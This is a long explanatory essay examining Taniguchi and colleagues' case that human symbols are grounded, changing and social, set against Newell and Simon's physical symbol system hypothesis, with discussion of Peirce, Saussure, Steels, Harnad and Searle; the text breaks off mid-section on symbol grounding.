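# Human symbols as grounded, changing and social: the argument against fixed, hand-designed symbol systems

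## The argument and the view it opposes

A symbol is something that stands for something else to the people who use it. Words are the richest example, and gestures and road signs are others. In artificial intelligence, the term has a narrower meaning, usually a token that a program stores and manipulates. For decades, researchers gave machines knowledge by writing down these tokens and what each one stood for. A *fixed top-down symbol system* is a set of symbols and meanings that a designer specifies in advance and that neither the users nor the machine's own experience changes.

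Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) argued in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* that designing fixed symbol systems by hand rests on a mistake about human symbols. They held that a symbol means nothing until something grounds or interprets it, that no one can dictate a single correct set of symbols, and that what an individual has in mind differs from what the community shares. They were criticizing both this habit among programmers and a famous hypothesis about intelligence, but their argument is much stronger against the habit.

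### A robot and its designer's cup

Picture a household robot whose designer has written its knowledge in predicate logic, the standard notation of mathematical logic. Predicates in this notation stand for properties and relations, constants stand for particular objects, and variables range over all the objects there are. The designer therefore starts with a list. Cup, Vessel, HasHandle and On go down as predicates, and cup1, cup2 and table1 as names for things in the kitchen. Next come facts, such as On(cup1, table1), and then definitions and rules. The definition of a cup might be:

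*For every x, Cup(x) if and only if Vessel(x) and HasHandle(x) and x holds less than 400 ml.*

Another rule ties the word to an action: when a person asks for a cup, the system finds an x for which Cup(x) is true and hands it over.

The robot does well as long as the kitchen matches the list. If it knows that cup1 is on table1 and that table1 is by the window, it can infer that there is a cup by the window, and the inference is valid whatever the predicates mean. But when a guest asks for a cup in a house that has only handleless tea bowls, the robot reports that there are none. When the daughter takes a steel flask to school and the family starts calling it her cup, the robot still brings china. Grandfather says "cup" for anything he drinks tea from, and nobody else does. The robot's logic is sound in all these cases, but the designer fixed one meaning of "cup" for everyone, and the household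 uses the word in other ways.

*Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up survey by a larger international group, uses a similar example. A person says "give me the cup", and the robot has to turn those words into a series of movements, using only the context and its surroundings to work out which cup is meant and how to hand it over.

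### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Predicate logic is only a notation, and people can use it without holding any view about minds. The claim that symbol manipulation is the basis of intelligence came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who stated it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as one containing physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into larger patterns called expressions, or symbol structures. The system also contains processes that create, alter, copy and destroy expressions. In the robot, the stored pattern for "Cup" is a symbol, Cup(cup1) is an expression, and the routine that derives a new fact from two old ones is a process.

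Two further notions connect these patterns to things and to actions. An expression *designates* an object when having the expression lets the system "affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". For example, the robot's token designates a cup if the token lets the robot find the cup, pick it up, or steer around it. The system *interprets* an expression when the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, which is how a stored program runs.

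Newell and Simon then added some requirements. Any symbol may designate any expression. Every process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it. The system can create any expression and modify it in any way, expressions persist until something changes or deletes them, and the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to this description, and a machine that ran LISP, a programming language for manipulating lists of symbols, would come closer still.

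They then stated the hypothesis that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Their standard for general intelligence was the human one of behaving, in any real situation, in ways that suit the system's ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

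They offered this as an empirical generalisation, like the cell doctrine in biology or the germ theory of disease, that could turn out false. The evidence for sufficiency was the growing number of programs that played chess, solved puzzles or handled some natural language. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs had modelled how people solve problems. If the hypothesis holds, they said, people show symbolic behaviour because they are physical symbol systems. Four years later Newell (1980), in *Physical symbol systems*, treated this last step as a conjecture. The theory defines its own notion of a symbol, and it is a further hypothesis that this notion covers the symbols people use every day.

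Newell and Simon traced the roots of their idea to the logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell, which treated mathematics as a game with meaningless tokens, and they remarked that logic had first advanced "by walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning and human symbols". They thought that list processing, a programming technique from 1956, had brought reference back, because the lists held symbols that gave access to other structures. Their definition therefore differs from the robot's fixed list in requiring designation, meaning some working access to an object, and in describing a machine that produces "an evolving collection of symbol structures". A physical symbol system could rewrite its own entry for cups every evening and still satisfy the definition.

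However, Newell and Simon's clearest model of designation was an address in computer memory that gives access to another list, which is a limited model of how a symbol could help a robot reach a cup in a cupboard. Their definition permits the entry for "cup" to change, but it doesn't explain how the entry should change to match what the family has started to say. A robot with the unchanging list and one that learns would both be physical symbol systems.

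Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He proposed that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He reported that once his group built robots this way, the need for traditional symbolic representations faded, since "the world is its own best model". Taniguchi and colleagues took up the criticism in 2015 but thought that Brooks's method, which they likened to building an insect, would hardly lead to a machine that talks.

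### What the 2015 survey wanted and what it charged

Taniguchi and colleagues wanted to build robots that people would be glad to live and talk with for the long term. They observed that even an entertainment robot with good speech recognition would bore its owner if it acted on "finite hand-coded rules". To work out what a speaker intends, a robot must draw on objects, situations, habits and a shared history, because sentences do not correspond one to one with states of the world. It must also learn new words. The group's research programme, symbol emergence in robotics, aimed to build robots that learn almost everything from their own stream of sensory and motor data and from interacting with people.

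They contrasted this aim with the tradition of symbolic logic. They wrote that in predicate logic the predicates and variables are given in advance, on the assumption that the world divides into discrete symbols and that the symbol system is deterministic and static. Applied to human language, this means assuming that everyone has the same symbol system and that it does not change over time. They acknowledged that this approximation had solved many problems, as linear control theory has in engineering, but said that these assumptions "have misled many researchers over the past four decades". They added that Newell and Simon's hypothesis was no exception.

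The charge fits the household robot exactly but fits the hypothesis badly, because a system that can modify any expression is not static by definition, and nothing in the 1976 lecture requires two such systems to share a vocabulary. In 2018 Taniguchi and colleagues repeated the complaint more specifically, saying that the hypothesis assumes symbols that have no explicit connection to real-world information and whose meaning does not vary with context. As evidence they quoted the opening of Newell and Simon's definition, but they stopped just before the sentences about processes that modify expressions, the wider world of objects, and designation. Their description better fits common practice in the field that grew up around the hypothesis.

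In place of the assumptions they rejected, Taniguchi and colleagues put three characteristics of human symbols, which they labelled C1, C2 and C3:

- **C1, the grounded claim:** "A symbol does not have any meaning without being grounded or interpreted."
- **C2, the dynamic claim:** in human society there is no "objectively true symbol system that can be determined in top-down manner".
- **C3, the social claim:** "An individual representation system and the socially shared symbol system are not same."

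They presented all three as standard ideas in semiotics, the study of signs that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce and Ferdinand de Saussure. The kitchen example illustrates each one. The token for "Cup" gets its meaning from the designer who reads it, a point the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made in 1990. The family's use of the word changed when the flask arrived. Grandfather's notion of a cup differs from the family's.

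The dynamic claim, as worded, denies that there is one correct symbol system for an authority to lay down, but it does not mention change. A language could in principle be a pure convention, no truer than any other, and stay the same for a thousand years. The authors clearly meant both that no system is uniquely correct and that symbol systems change, since they were answering the charge that logic treats symbols as static, and elsewhere they described symbol systems as constantly changing. The argument needs both claims, and they require different evidence.

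### Two senses of "top-down"

Taniguchi and colleagues also used "top-down" in two senses in the same survey. They objected to top-down predicates, meaning those a designer specifies, but in the next part they described the "top-down constraints" that a language places on everyone who speaks it. A person who ignores the community's words, grammar and customs cannot get ideas across or cooperate with others. In 2018 Taniguchi and colleagues made the point more strongly, writing that an agent is free to form whatever categories it likes, but once it communicates, its signs "must be standardized throughout its community".

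A child in an English-speaking home learns the word "cup" and cannot simply decide that it means "shoe", yet nobody designed the word. Other speakers' habits constrain how the child uses it, and speakers change those habits slightly as they talk. Taniguchi and colleagues called this a micro-macro loop, in which exchanges between individuals build up the language and the language in turn limits the exchanges.

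C2 is a claim about designers and other authorities. If it were about inherited constraint, it would be false by the authors' own account, because they held that every speaker is under such constraint. It is clearer to use "top-down" only for what a designer specifies, as in "fixed top-down symbol system", and to call the other kind *inherited constraint*. The distinction also matters to the argument, because inherited constraint gives the robot a reason to take the family's usage into account.

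### The argument step by step

With the terms separated, the reasoning looks like this.

1. A symbol means nothing unless something grounds or interprets it.
2. No one can fix the true symbol system of a society from above, and shared symbols change.
3. What an individual has in mind differs from what the community shares.
4. A fixed top-down symbol system leaves all of this out. Its tokens have only the meaning that the designer reads into them, its entries stay as written, and it treats one list as both the machine's own categories and everybody's language.
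5. Therefore a fixed top-down symbol system is a wrong account of human symbols.
6. A machine that must talk with people has to match the symbols those people use.
7. Therefore a fixed top-down symbol system is not enough for a machine that must talk with people.
8. Human thought does not run on discrete tokens.
9. Therefore the physical symbol system hypothesis is false.

Lines 5, 7 and 9 are increasingly strong conclusions, which Taniguchi and colleagues did not distinguish. Line 5 is only about human symbols, so one can accept it and still think predicate logic is an excellent tool for scheduling trains.

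Line 7 is about machines, and it does not follow from C1 to C3 alone. How a family uses the word "cup" matters for a household robot, which has to understand the family, but not for a robot that sorts parcels by barcode. Line 6 is the premise that connects the three claims to machines. The authors did not list it with them, but they relied on it throughout and came close to stating it in their closing pages, where they wrote that a robot that is to live and work with people "must adapt to the human symbol system".

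The "match" in line 6 has to be a match in use, so that the robot brings the flask when the daughter asks for her cup. It cannot require the robot to have the same thing inside it as people do, because by the social claim the family members differ inside too, and they still manage to ask each other for cups. This leaves open how the robot works internally and how good the match must be. A rough match may be enough for a robot that fetches twenty kinds of object, but not for one meant to keep someone company for ten years, which is the kind Taniguchi and colleagues had in mind.

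Line 9 is about how minds work, and it is where Taniguchi and colleagues went furthest. In 2018 they wrote that Newell and Simon's hypothesis is "simply wrong", objecting that it leads people to treat the words we exchange and the tokens in our heads as the same thing. Their reason is in line 8. They thought it fair to assume that the brain has no strictly discrete internal representations, and more likely that it uses continuous, probabilistic and distributed ones, such as patterns of activity across many neurons. Later in the survey they drop the hedge and write, "There are no discrete tokens in our brain".

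If that is right, it would count against the "necessary" half of the hypothesis, since people would be generally intelligent without being physical symbol systems. The "sufficient" half could still be true, because a large enough symbol-manipulating machine might be intelligent even if brains work differently. Taniguchi and colleagues said that researchers who build systems for the real world have in practice given up the hypothesis. That is a reason to doubt sufficiency, though a weaker one than a proof that physical symbol systems must fail.

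Even the "necessary" half of the hypothesis is harder to refute than the verdict "simply wrong" suggests. Newell and Simon said that an intelligent system will *prove upon analysis* to be a physical symbol system, and a defender can answer that continuous activity at the level of neurons might amount to symbols at a coarser level of description. The 2018 survey offers some support for this reply. It discusses mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches another do so, as possible neural stand-ins for the concept of an action. It describes whether the brain manipulates such representations in inference and planning as "largely unknown". The hypothesis depends on a closely related question, so this uncertainty is hard to reconcile with calling it "simply wrong".

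The dynamic and social claims are of little help here. *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (Nilsson, 2007) analyses some of the attacks on Newell and Simon, namely the claims that symbols need grounding, that non-symbolic processing is needed, and that brains are non-computational or "mindless". The claim about grounding is related to C1, but none of these attacks depends on whether a community's language changes or differs from what its members think. The family's new use of "cup" shows that the designer's list was out of date, but it isn't evidence about whether the daughter who started it thinks in discrete tokens.

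## What counts as a symbol in computing and in the study of signs

Taniguchi and colleagues presented their three claims as standard semiotics, a field with two founders who worked independently and defined its basic terms differently. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the study of signs as close to logic, while the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure thought of it as part of the study of social life. They used the word "symbol" in nearly opposite senses, and computer scientists gave it a third meaning in the 1950s. Much of the dispute over Newell and Simon's hypothesis depends on which sense a writer means.

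### Peirce's sign, object and interpretant

Peirce described a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". Sebeok (1991), in *A Sign is Just a Sign*, dates the definition to about 1897 and presents it alongside an older medieval formula, that something stands for something else. Peirce added the "somebody", meaning that a sign has to have some effect on whoever interprets it.

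Peirce's account has three parts. The *sign* is the form, such as the sound of the word "cup". The *object* is what the sign stands for, such as a china cup. The *interpretant* is the sense made of the sign, which links it to its object. When a guest hears "pass me the cup", the interpretant might be the thought of the china cup, or even the guest's hand reaching for it. The interpretant is the word's effect on the guest, who is the interpreter. Peirce calls this whole process *semiosis*.

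A sign connects to its object through an interpretant, so the same sound can lead listeners to different objects. If the daughter of the household asks for "my cup", her brother reaches for the steel flask and the guest reaches for the china. A list that pairs each word with one kind of thing cannot represent this difference.

Peirce also held that an interpretant is itself a sign. Sebeok illustrates this with the word "horse", whose interpretants include "mare" and "colt", a dictionary definition, the French *cheval*, the scientific name of the species, cave paintings, and an actual horse that someone points at. Any of these can add to a person's understanding of horses and can have further interpretants. Sebeok also admits that Peirce's writings contain no single, settled definition of "interpretant".

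Peirce classified signs by how they relate to their objects, and two examples from Sebeok illustrate his categories. In the first, a French teacher holds up a picture of a horse, an American pupil says "horse", and the teacher shakes his head and says "cheval". The picture is an *icon* because it stands for horses by looking like one. In the second, a hunter studies hoofprints in the snow and concludes that a bull elk is trotting ahead. The prints are an *index* because they have a real connection to the elk, as smoke does to fire. The word "cheval" is a *symbol* because it stands for horses only by a convention among French speakers, so someone who doesn't know French could learn something from the picture or the prints but not from the word.

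In 2015, Taniguchi and colleagues adopted Peirce's triad, writing that his semiotics defines a *symbol* as a process with three elements. But Peirce applied the triad to signs in general and called only the conventional ones symbols. In 2018, Taniguchi and colleagues added that any stimulus can serve as the sign in a symbol, which would include smoke as a sign of fire. This definition is too broad for their purposes, because no community agreed to link smoke with fire and no community can change that link. Their claims that symbols are dynamic and social make sense for conventional signs, above all words, and the rest of this report treats them as claims about those signs.

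### Saussure's signifier and signified

In *Course in General Linguistics*, which two colleagues compiled from students' lecture notes after his death, Saussure (1916) criticized as naive the view that a language is a list of words, each corresponding to the thing it names. He objected that this view assumes ready-made ideas that exist before words do, and that it makes linking a name to a thing look very simple. The designer of the household robot worked from such a list and had fixed the idea of a cup before anyone in the family had spoken.

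Saussure proposed that a linguistic sign joins a concept, which he called the *signified*, to a "sound-image", which he called the *signifier*. The sound-image is the mental impression of a sound, which we notice when we silently recite a poem. In the Latin word *arbor*, the signifier is the impression of the word's sounds and the signified is the concept of a tree. Both are in the mind, and a physical tree is not part of the sign.

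Saussure's first principle was *arbitrariness*, which means that nothing in a meaning requires the particular form that expresses it. The idea of a sister has no inner connection with the sounds of the French word *soeur*, and the idea of an ox is expressed by *boeuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. By "arbitrary" he meant that the form is "unmotivated", not that speakers are free to pick their own words. Words that imitate sounds seem to be an exception, but he argued that they are few and partly conventional (a dog's bark is "bow-wow" in English and *ouaoua* in French), and that they lose their imitative character over time. *Pigeon*, for example, comes from an imitative word in Vulgar Latin but no longer sounds like a bird.

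Saussure considered using "symbol" for the signifier but decided against it because a symbol "is never wholly arbitrary" and keeps some trace of a natural bond with its meaning. A pair of scales stands for justice, for example, and a chariot could not simply take its place. Peirce uses "symbol" for signs that depend on convention, such as the word "cup", which is not a symbol in Saussure's sense. The claim that symbols are arbitrary therefore fits Peirce's definition but contradicts Saussure's.

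Saussure also held that part of a word's *value* depends on its place among other words. In his example, retold in Chandler's online textbook *Semiotics for Beginners*, French *mouton* and English *sheep* can mean the same thing but differ in value, because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both. Similarly, "cup" refers to fewer things in a house where people also say "mug" and "beaker". On Saussure's view, a designer who writes an entry for "cup" without considering "mug" has left out part of the word's value.

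However, arbitrariness alone does not distinguish human symbols from the tokens in a program. Newell and Simon required that any symbol be able to designate any expression, which is much the same principle applied to a machine. The robot's designer could have spelled the token for cups in any way, so a fixed list written by one person is as arbitrary as the vocabulary of French.

### Computer symbols and human symbols

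Luc Steels, who has spent years getting robots to develop vocabularies, thought that using the word "symbol" in both computing and the study of signs had done damage. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) writes that AI researchers "hijacked" the word in the late 1950s for use in programming languages. He proposed calling the symbols of computer science *c-symbols* and the older, meaning-oriented symbols of the arts, humanities and social sciences *m-symbols*. Plainer names for the two are *computer symbol* and *human symbol*.

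Steels takes his example of a computer symbol from the programming language LISP, where a symbol is an address in the computer's memory. The structure at that address contains a string of characters, the "print name", which the system uses when it reads the symbol in or writes it out. The structure may also hold a value that the program has temporarily attached to the symbol, the definition of a function, and an open-ended list of properties. For a symbol CUP, the print name would be the letters C, U and P, and the property list might record a capacity of 400 ml. Steels says a typical LISP program may use hundreds of thousands of such symbols, creating them as it runs and reclaiming the memory afterwards. He regards them as a handy abstraction, like an array. A programmer can write a neural network in LISP, using computer symbols throughout, without taking a position on whether people think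 in symbols.

Human symbols, as Steels describes them, do much more than symbols in computing. He starts from a version of Peirce's triad, which links a symbol, an object and a concept, and adds that people jump between these links in ways that logic doesn't justify. For example, when a diner says "the Bordeaux, please," people understand that the city's name refers to a bottle of wine.

His best illustration is a drawing of a British double-decker bus by a four-year-old girl called Monica. Some viewers take it for a garden with someone watering the plants, and others for a kitchen with a cook. The conductor stands large in the middle with a ticket machine, which, her mother explained, made a loud "ping". The windows grow bigger towards the front, where a child most wants to sit. Monica drew what mattered to her about buses, and viewers have to work out what that was. LISP will store any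 property that a programmer attaches to CUP, but it can't determine which properties matter to anyone.

Whether the spoken word "cup" is a symbol depends on which of these definitions one uses.

| Usage | What "symbol" means | Is the word "cup" a symbol? |
|---|---|---|
| LISP, as Steels describes it | An address in memory with a print name and properties | No, though a program may borrow its spelling |
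| Newell and Simon | A physical pattern that can enter into expressions and designate things | Only on a further hypothesis |
| Peirce | A sign that stands for its object by convention | Yes |
| Saussure | A sign that keeps some natural tie to its meaning | No, it is an arbitrary sign |
| Taniguchi and colleagues | The whole relation of sign, object and interpretant | It is the sign within a symbol |

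### Which traditions support which claim

In 2015, Taniguchi and colleagues listed the three claims and wrote that these characteristics "have been widely accepted in semiotics" and in the humanities more broadly. Their one reference for this was Chandler's student textbook *Semiotics: The Basics* (2002). But semioticians share few assumptions for a textbook to report. They come from linguistics, philosophy, anthropology, literature and media studies, and have no common theory or method. Each claim has supporters in the field, though often different ones.

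Peirce gives the best support for the claim that a symbol means nothing unless it is grounded or interpreted. His sentence "Nothing is a sign unless it is interpreted as a sign", which Chandler quotes at the start of his chapter on signs, supports the word "interpreted". It gives much less support to "grounded", if grounding means a connection between a symbol and the world that needs no outside reader. Peirce's interpretants include dictionary definitions and translations, and a machine could store any number of those without ever having encountered the things they refer to.

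Saussure's model of the sign does not help with grounding. As Chandler explains, it "brackets the referent", leaving things in the world out of the sign, and Saussure took meaning to lie in the relations of signs to one another. Critics of symbolic AI make a similar complaint about tokens that get their meaning only from other tokens. In 2018 Taniguchi and colleagues said that Saussure's view resembles symbolic AI, yet they described his signified as a "referent", which his model leaves out. They also said that Peirce and Saussure agree that a sign with no direct or indirect link to objects or events is essentially meaningless. For this they cited Harnad's 1990 paper, a cognitive science paper about grounding computer symbols.

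In *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976), the Italian semiotician and novelist Umberto Eco defined semiotics as the study of everything that people can take as a sign. He added that what a sign stands for need not exist, or be anywhere in particular, when someone uses the sign. He even described semiotics as the study of whatever people can use to lie. For Eco, the word "unicorn" counts as a sign even though unicorns don't exist. He agrees that signs need interpretation, but he would resist a rule that each must connect to something real.

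In the recent semiotic literature, the closest idea to grounding is the emphasis on the body. Walsh Matthews and Danesi (2019), in *AI: A Semiotic Perspective*, hold that a computer processes input while a human mind interprets it. They call it a basic principle of semiotics that history and bodily experience connect expressions, symbols and traditions, though they assert this more than they argue for it. They also report that semioticians had so far paid little attention to AI. If they are right, semioticians in 2015 had no wide agreement about what any of the three claims implies for machines.

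The dynamic claim holds up better, although its two halves draw on scholars who disagreed with each other. Arbitrariness supports the idea that no symbol system is uniquely true. If nothing about oxen favours *Ochs* over *boeuf*, an authority has no factual basis for choosing between them. Chandler extends the principle from words to categories, writing that every language divides reality up arbitrarily. Taniguchi and colleagues said the same in their discussion of Saussure, but later in the same survey they concluded that human symbols are not completely arbitrary. They pointed to a robot that handled household objects and, from sight, sound and touch, formed categories like those people form, without needing the human symbol system.

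Arbitrariness does not show that symbols change. Saussure thought it helps keep them the same, since people with no reason to prefer one word to another have no reason to replace the one they inherited. One of his critics, the Russian linguist Valentin Voloshinov, makes a better case for change. In *Marxism and the Philosophy of Language* (1929), he attacked Saussure's school for treating a language as a stable system of forms that stay the same each time someone uses them. He argued that speakers care about a word because it can adapt to a new situation, and that understanding a word means grasping what it means here and now, whereas merely recognising the same form is how one responds to a signal. He also thought that different social classes using the same language pull its words in different directions. On his view, the daughter who calls her flask a cup is adapting a word as speakers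 ordinarily do, not making a mistake that a better definition would fix.

The social claim, about the gap between individual and community, has the least support. Peirce's theory allows for such a gap, since two people can form different interpretants of the same sign. Saussure drew a related but different distinction, between a community's language and individual acts of speaking. Structuralism, which built on Saussure, mostly counts against the idea of a gap. Structuralists held that a language supplies the categories in which its speakers perceive and think, and the more fully that is true, the less any speaker's thinking differs from the shared system. Taniguchi and colleagues rejected this view as an exaggeration and turned to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget to show that individuals build up categories of their own.

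Voloshinov's views also fit this argument awkwardly. He thought that the individual mind is itself made of signs and that people acquire these signs from one another, so even silent inner speech is social. He would have doubted that anyone has a private set of categories to contrast with the public one.

Stuart Hall's essay "Encoding/decoding", first presented in 1973, is good evidence that one community can contain several shared readings of the same message, but much weaker evidence of how one person's inner categories differ from everyone else's. Hall, who directed the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies at Birmingham, argued that the people who make a television programme put a meaning into it and that viewers may take out a different one. Suppose a news report says that holding down wages is in the national interest. One viewer accepts this, a worker may accept it in general and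 still be ready to strike for better pay, and a third viewer hears "class interest" each time the reporter says "national interest". All three know the language perfectly well. Hall explicitly warned against thinking of such differences as private or random, because they cluster by social position. He would probably have looked to where the grandfather grew up to explain why he says "cup" for anything he drinks tea from.

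The sentence about wide acceptance is therefore accurate for a loose version of the three claims. Few semioticians would deny that signs need interpreting or that they vary between communities. But the schools differ, or have little to say, on the stricter versions that would trouble a robot's designer, which concern contact with the world and what is inside one person's head.

### What AI could borrow from the humanities

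In *Symbol grounding for generative AI*, Neumann and Dirksen (2025) think that the humanities can help AI with meaning. In their view, people negotiate meaning among objects, symbols and human practices, so it is not a two-way relation between an object and a brain or an AI. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which the same eye movement may be an involuntary twitch or a conspiratorial signal, depending on the situation. Their triad puts human practices where Peirce has the interpretant, which makes meaning more social than his definition requires.

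The argument comes with a method. Researchers study a group closely, write rules describing what its members do under which conditions, and attach the supporting passages of evidence to each rule. A computer simulation runs the rules and strings the passages together into a story of events that did not happen. The researchers then interpret the story line by line to judge whether it is plausible.

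Their illustration uses police interrogations about a group of drug dealers who had begun killing one another. Some victims of threats had paid up, while others had tried to kill the person who threatened them. The researchers explained the difference by whether the victim understood the threat as a demand to honour a norm of trust or as a violation of it. In one simulated story, a man who suspects his partner of embezzlement meets him at their lawyer's office to get his money back, and the partner complies. In the real case, three thugs with machine guns were waiting there.

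The example shows that a phrase like "a meeting at the lawyer's" can carry a lot of meaning that no list of definitions would supply, but it does not show a machine grounding its symbols. People interpret the evidence before the simulation runs and the stories afterwards, and Neumann and Dirksen themselves call the resulting connection with human practices indirect. The program's rules mean something to the researchers who read them, much as the token Cup means something to the robot's designer. They offer AI a disciplined way for people to supply the meaning, which may well be useful.

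### Does the argument change the subject?

A defender of Newell and Simon can accept that human symbols are grounded, changing and social, because these claims use "symbol" in a different sense. Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern inside a system of a certain kind, while the claims are about words, gestures and road signs.

Steels wrote that using "symbol" for both the symbols in computer programs and the symbols people use had caused "probably the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science". He said philosophers and cognitive scientists read AI papers with the human sense in mind and assumed that anyone who used a symbolic programming language must hold a doctrine about human symbols. He thought most of their rejection of traditional AI came from this mistake.

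Taniguchi and colleagues called Steels's distinction crucially important and used it to argue that Harnad's grounding problem starts from the wrong kind of symbol, but they did not use it to check their own criticism of Newell and Simon. They also altered it, equating a system of computer symbols with an individual's internal representations and a system of human symbols with what a society shares. For Steels, a computer symbol is a programming device. He uses a separate term, *c-representation*, for the information structures that computers and brains work with, and he says that brains must use them. He also thinks it unwarranted to reject symbolic c-representations for tasks such as language processing and expert problem solving. He places the difference between the individual and the community entirely within human symbols, because each person keeps a network of symbols, objects and concepts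 that is never quite the same as anyone else's. So Steels, whom they cite for the distinction, would not draw their conclusion from it.

They would reply to the objection with the complaint Taniguchi and colleagues made in 2018, that classical AI itself failed to distinguish words from inner tokens. If it did, facts about words are fair evidence against classical AI.

Newell's own writing gives this reply a good deal of support, because it makes human symbols part of his subject. Port's *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, a 1999 handout for cognitive science students, collects the relevant passages from Newell's 1980 paper, including his conjecture that the theory's symbols are "the same symbols that we humans have and use every day". Newell also ruled out a defence that Steels later offered him. He complained that AI researchers were ambivalent about list-processing languages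 and treated them only as tools, when he thought LISP came close to a pure symbol system. Over a decade later, in a passage that Walsh Matthews and Danesi quote, Newell rejected the view that the computer was only a metaphor for the mind. He said it had generated a theory of mind, which was "another thing entirely".

Newell had not always made claims about the mind. In the same 1980 paper, he recalled that in the 1950s he and his colleagues kept insisting that computers manipulate symbols as well as numbers. He said their aim then was to change people's opinions about the computer, not about the nature of mind. A critic who brought up the mind in 1958 could fairly have been accused of changing the subject, but by 1980 that complaint was much weaker.

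But the reply shows only that human symbols are relevant to the hypothesis, not that they refute it. "The same symbols" can mean two things. It might mean that the word "cup" that the family shares and the token in the grandfather's head are a single item, so that a list of the shared words would also be a list of the tokens in his head. The social claim directly contradicts this. Or it might mean that they are the same *kind* of thing, so that when the grandfather uses the word, a physical pattern in him designates cups in the way Newell's theory describes.

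Newell's restatement favours the second reading. The hypothesis, he wrote, is that humans are instances of physical symbol systems, which is a statement about what goes on inside each person, not about the community. The grandfather and his granddaughter could then be two such systems that have different expressions for cups and revise them over the years, and the dynamic and social claims would both be true. Only the grounded claim would still challenge Newell's view, because designating cups might not be enough to give an inner pattern meaning.

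The reply works much better against the habits of people who build robots. Taniguchi and colleagues observed that roboticists tend to treat a symbol as a discrete element in the robot's memory that matches one word. They pointed to work on a humanoid robot whose researchers called a statistical model of a whole-body movement a "proto-symbol". People can fall into this habit without holding any theory about the mind, and the print name in LISP makes it easy. The household robot's designer types CUP, sees an English word on the screen, and supposes that the program now contains what the family means by it. If the designer had typed G17 instead, the program would have run the same way, but somebody would have had to ask what G17 has to do with cups.

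## First premise: a symbol means nothing until it is grounded or interpreted

*Interpreting* a symbol means taking it to stand for something. *Grounding* a symbol means connecting it to the world so that its meaning doesn't depend on an outside reader. The first premise joins these two conditions with "or", although a symbol can meet one without meeting the other.

A shopping list meets only the first condition. The word "eggs" can't detect an egg or respond to one, and is connected to eggs only when someone who knows English reads it. For the opposite case, suppose the household robot sorts crockery by what its camera and hands detect. It files everything cup-shaped under a label it has generated, G17, and loosens its grip whenever it applies that label. The label is tied to cups even though no person has ever read it. A follower of Peirce could object that the gentler grip is itself an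 interpretant, since the sense made of a sign can be an action. Even so, G17, unlike the shopping list, needs no outside reader.

For Taniguchi and colleagues, a symbol has meaning if it is either grounded or interpreted. Read literally, this premise doesn't count against the designer's list of symbols, because the designer interprets the token Cup and so gives it a meaning. An objection to the list needs the stronger premise, which Harnad argued for, that a machine's symbols should mean something even when nobody is reading them.

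### Learning Chinese from symbols alone

Harnad started from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle discussed a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when other characters come in, and he recognises them only by shape. With good enough rules, his answers would look like a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room. Some critics replied that the man may not understand but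 the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know that a story was about hamburgers.

Searle concluded that no program is by itself sufficient for understanding. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, his criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad criticized only symbolic programs and thought the problem had a solution.

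*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) begins by defining a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, combined by explicit rules that are themselves made of tokens. The rules operate only on the tokens' shapes, and an observer can interpret the whole system consistently. The household robot's list qualifies as a symbol system, but a thermostat doesn't. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but nothing inside it spells out that rule.

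Harnad then asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that up, and keeps going without finding out what any of them mean. The task is very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts because they have a first language and know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language, and he thought a purely symbolic model of the mind was in this position. He added that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help, a claim that now bears on language models.

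Any meaning that a reader finds in such a system, as in a book, is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". When the designer sees Cup(cup1) and thinks of crockery, the designer is supplying that meaning, and nothing in the tokens favours it. Someone could read "cup1" as a boat, "table1" as a pier, "on" as "moored at" and "the window" as a lighthouse, and the robot's inference about the cup by the window would be just as valid.

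Harnad said that grounding is a problem for people modeling minds, and that an automated dictionary can work with meanings supplied by its users. But he suspected that robots would perform better with grounded symbols. He blamed the lack of grounding for a familiar kind of error, in which a program describes a scene sensibly but then fails to account for the fact that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

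### How "zebra" gets its meaning

An obvious way to give a system's symbols meaning is to attach a camera to it. Harnad attributed a version of this idea to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, and he proposed building the connection from the senses upwards.

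An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of the shape that an object, such as a horse, casts on the retina. A creature can tell whether two views are the same, and how much they differ, by laying one copy over another, even if it doesn't know what a horse is.

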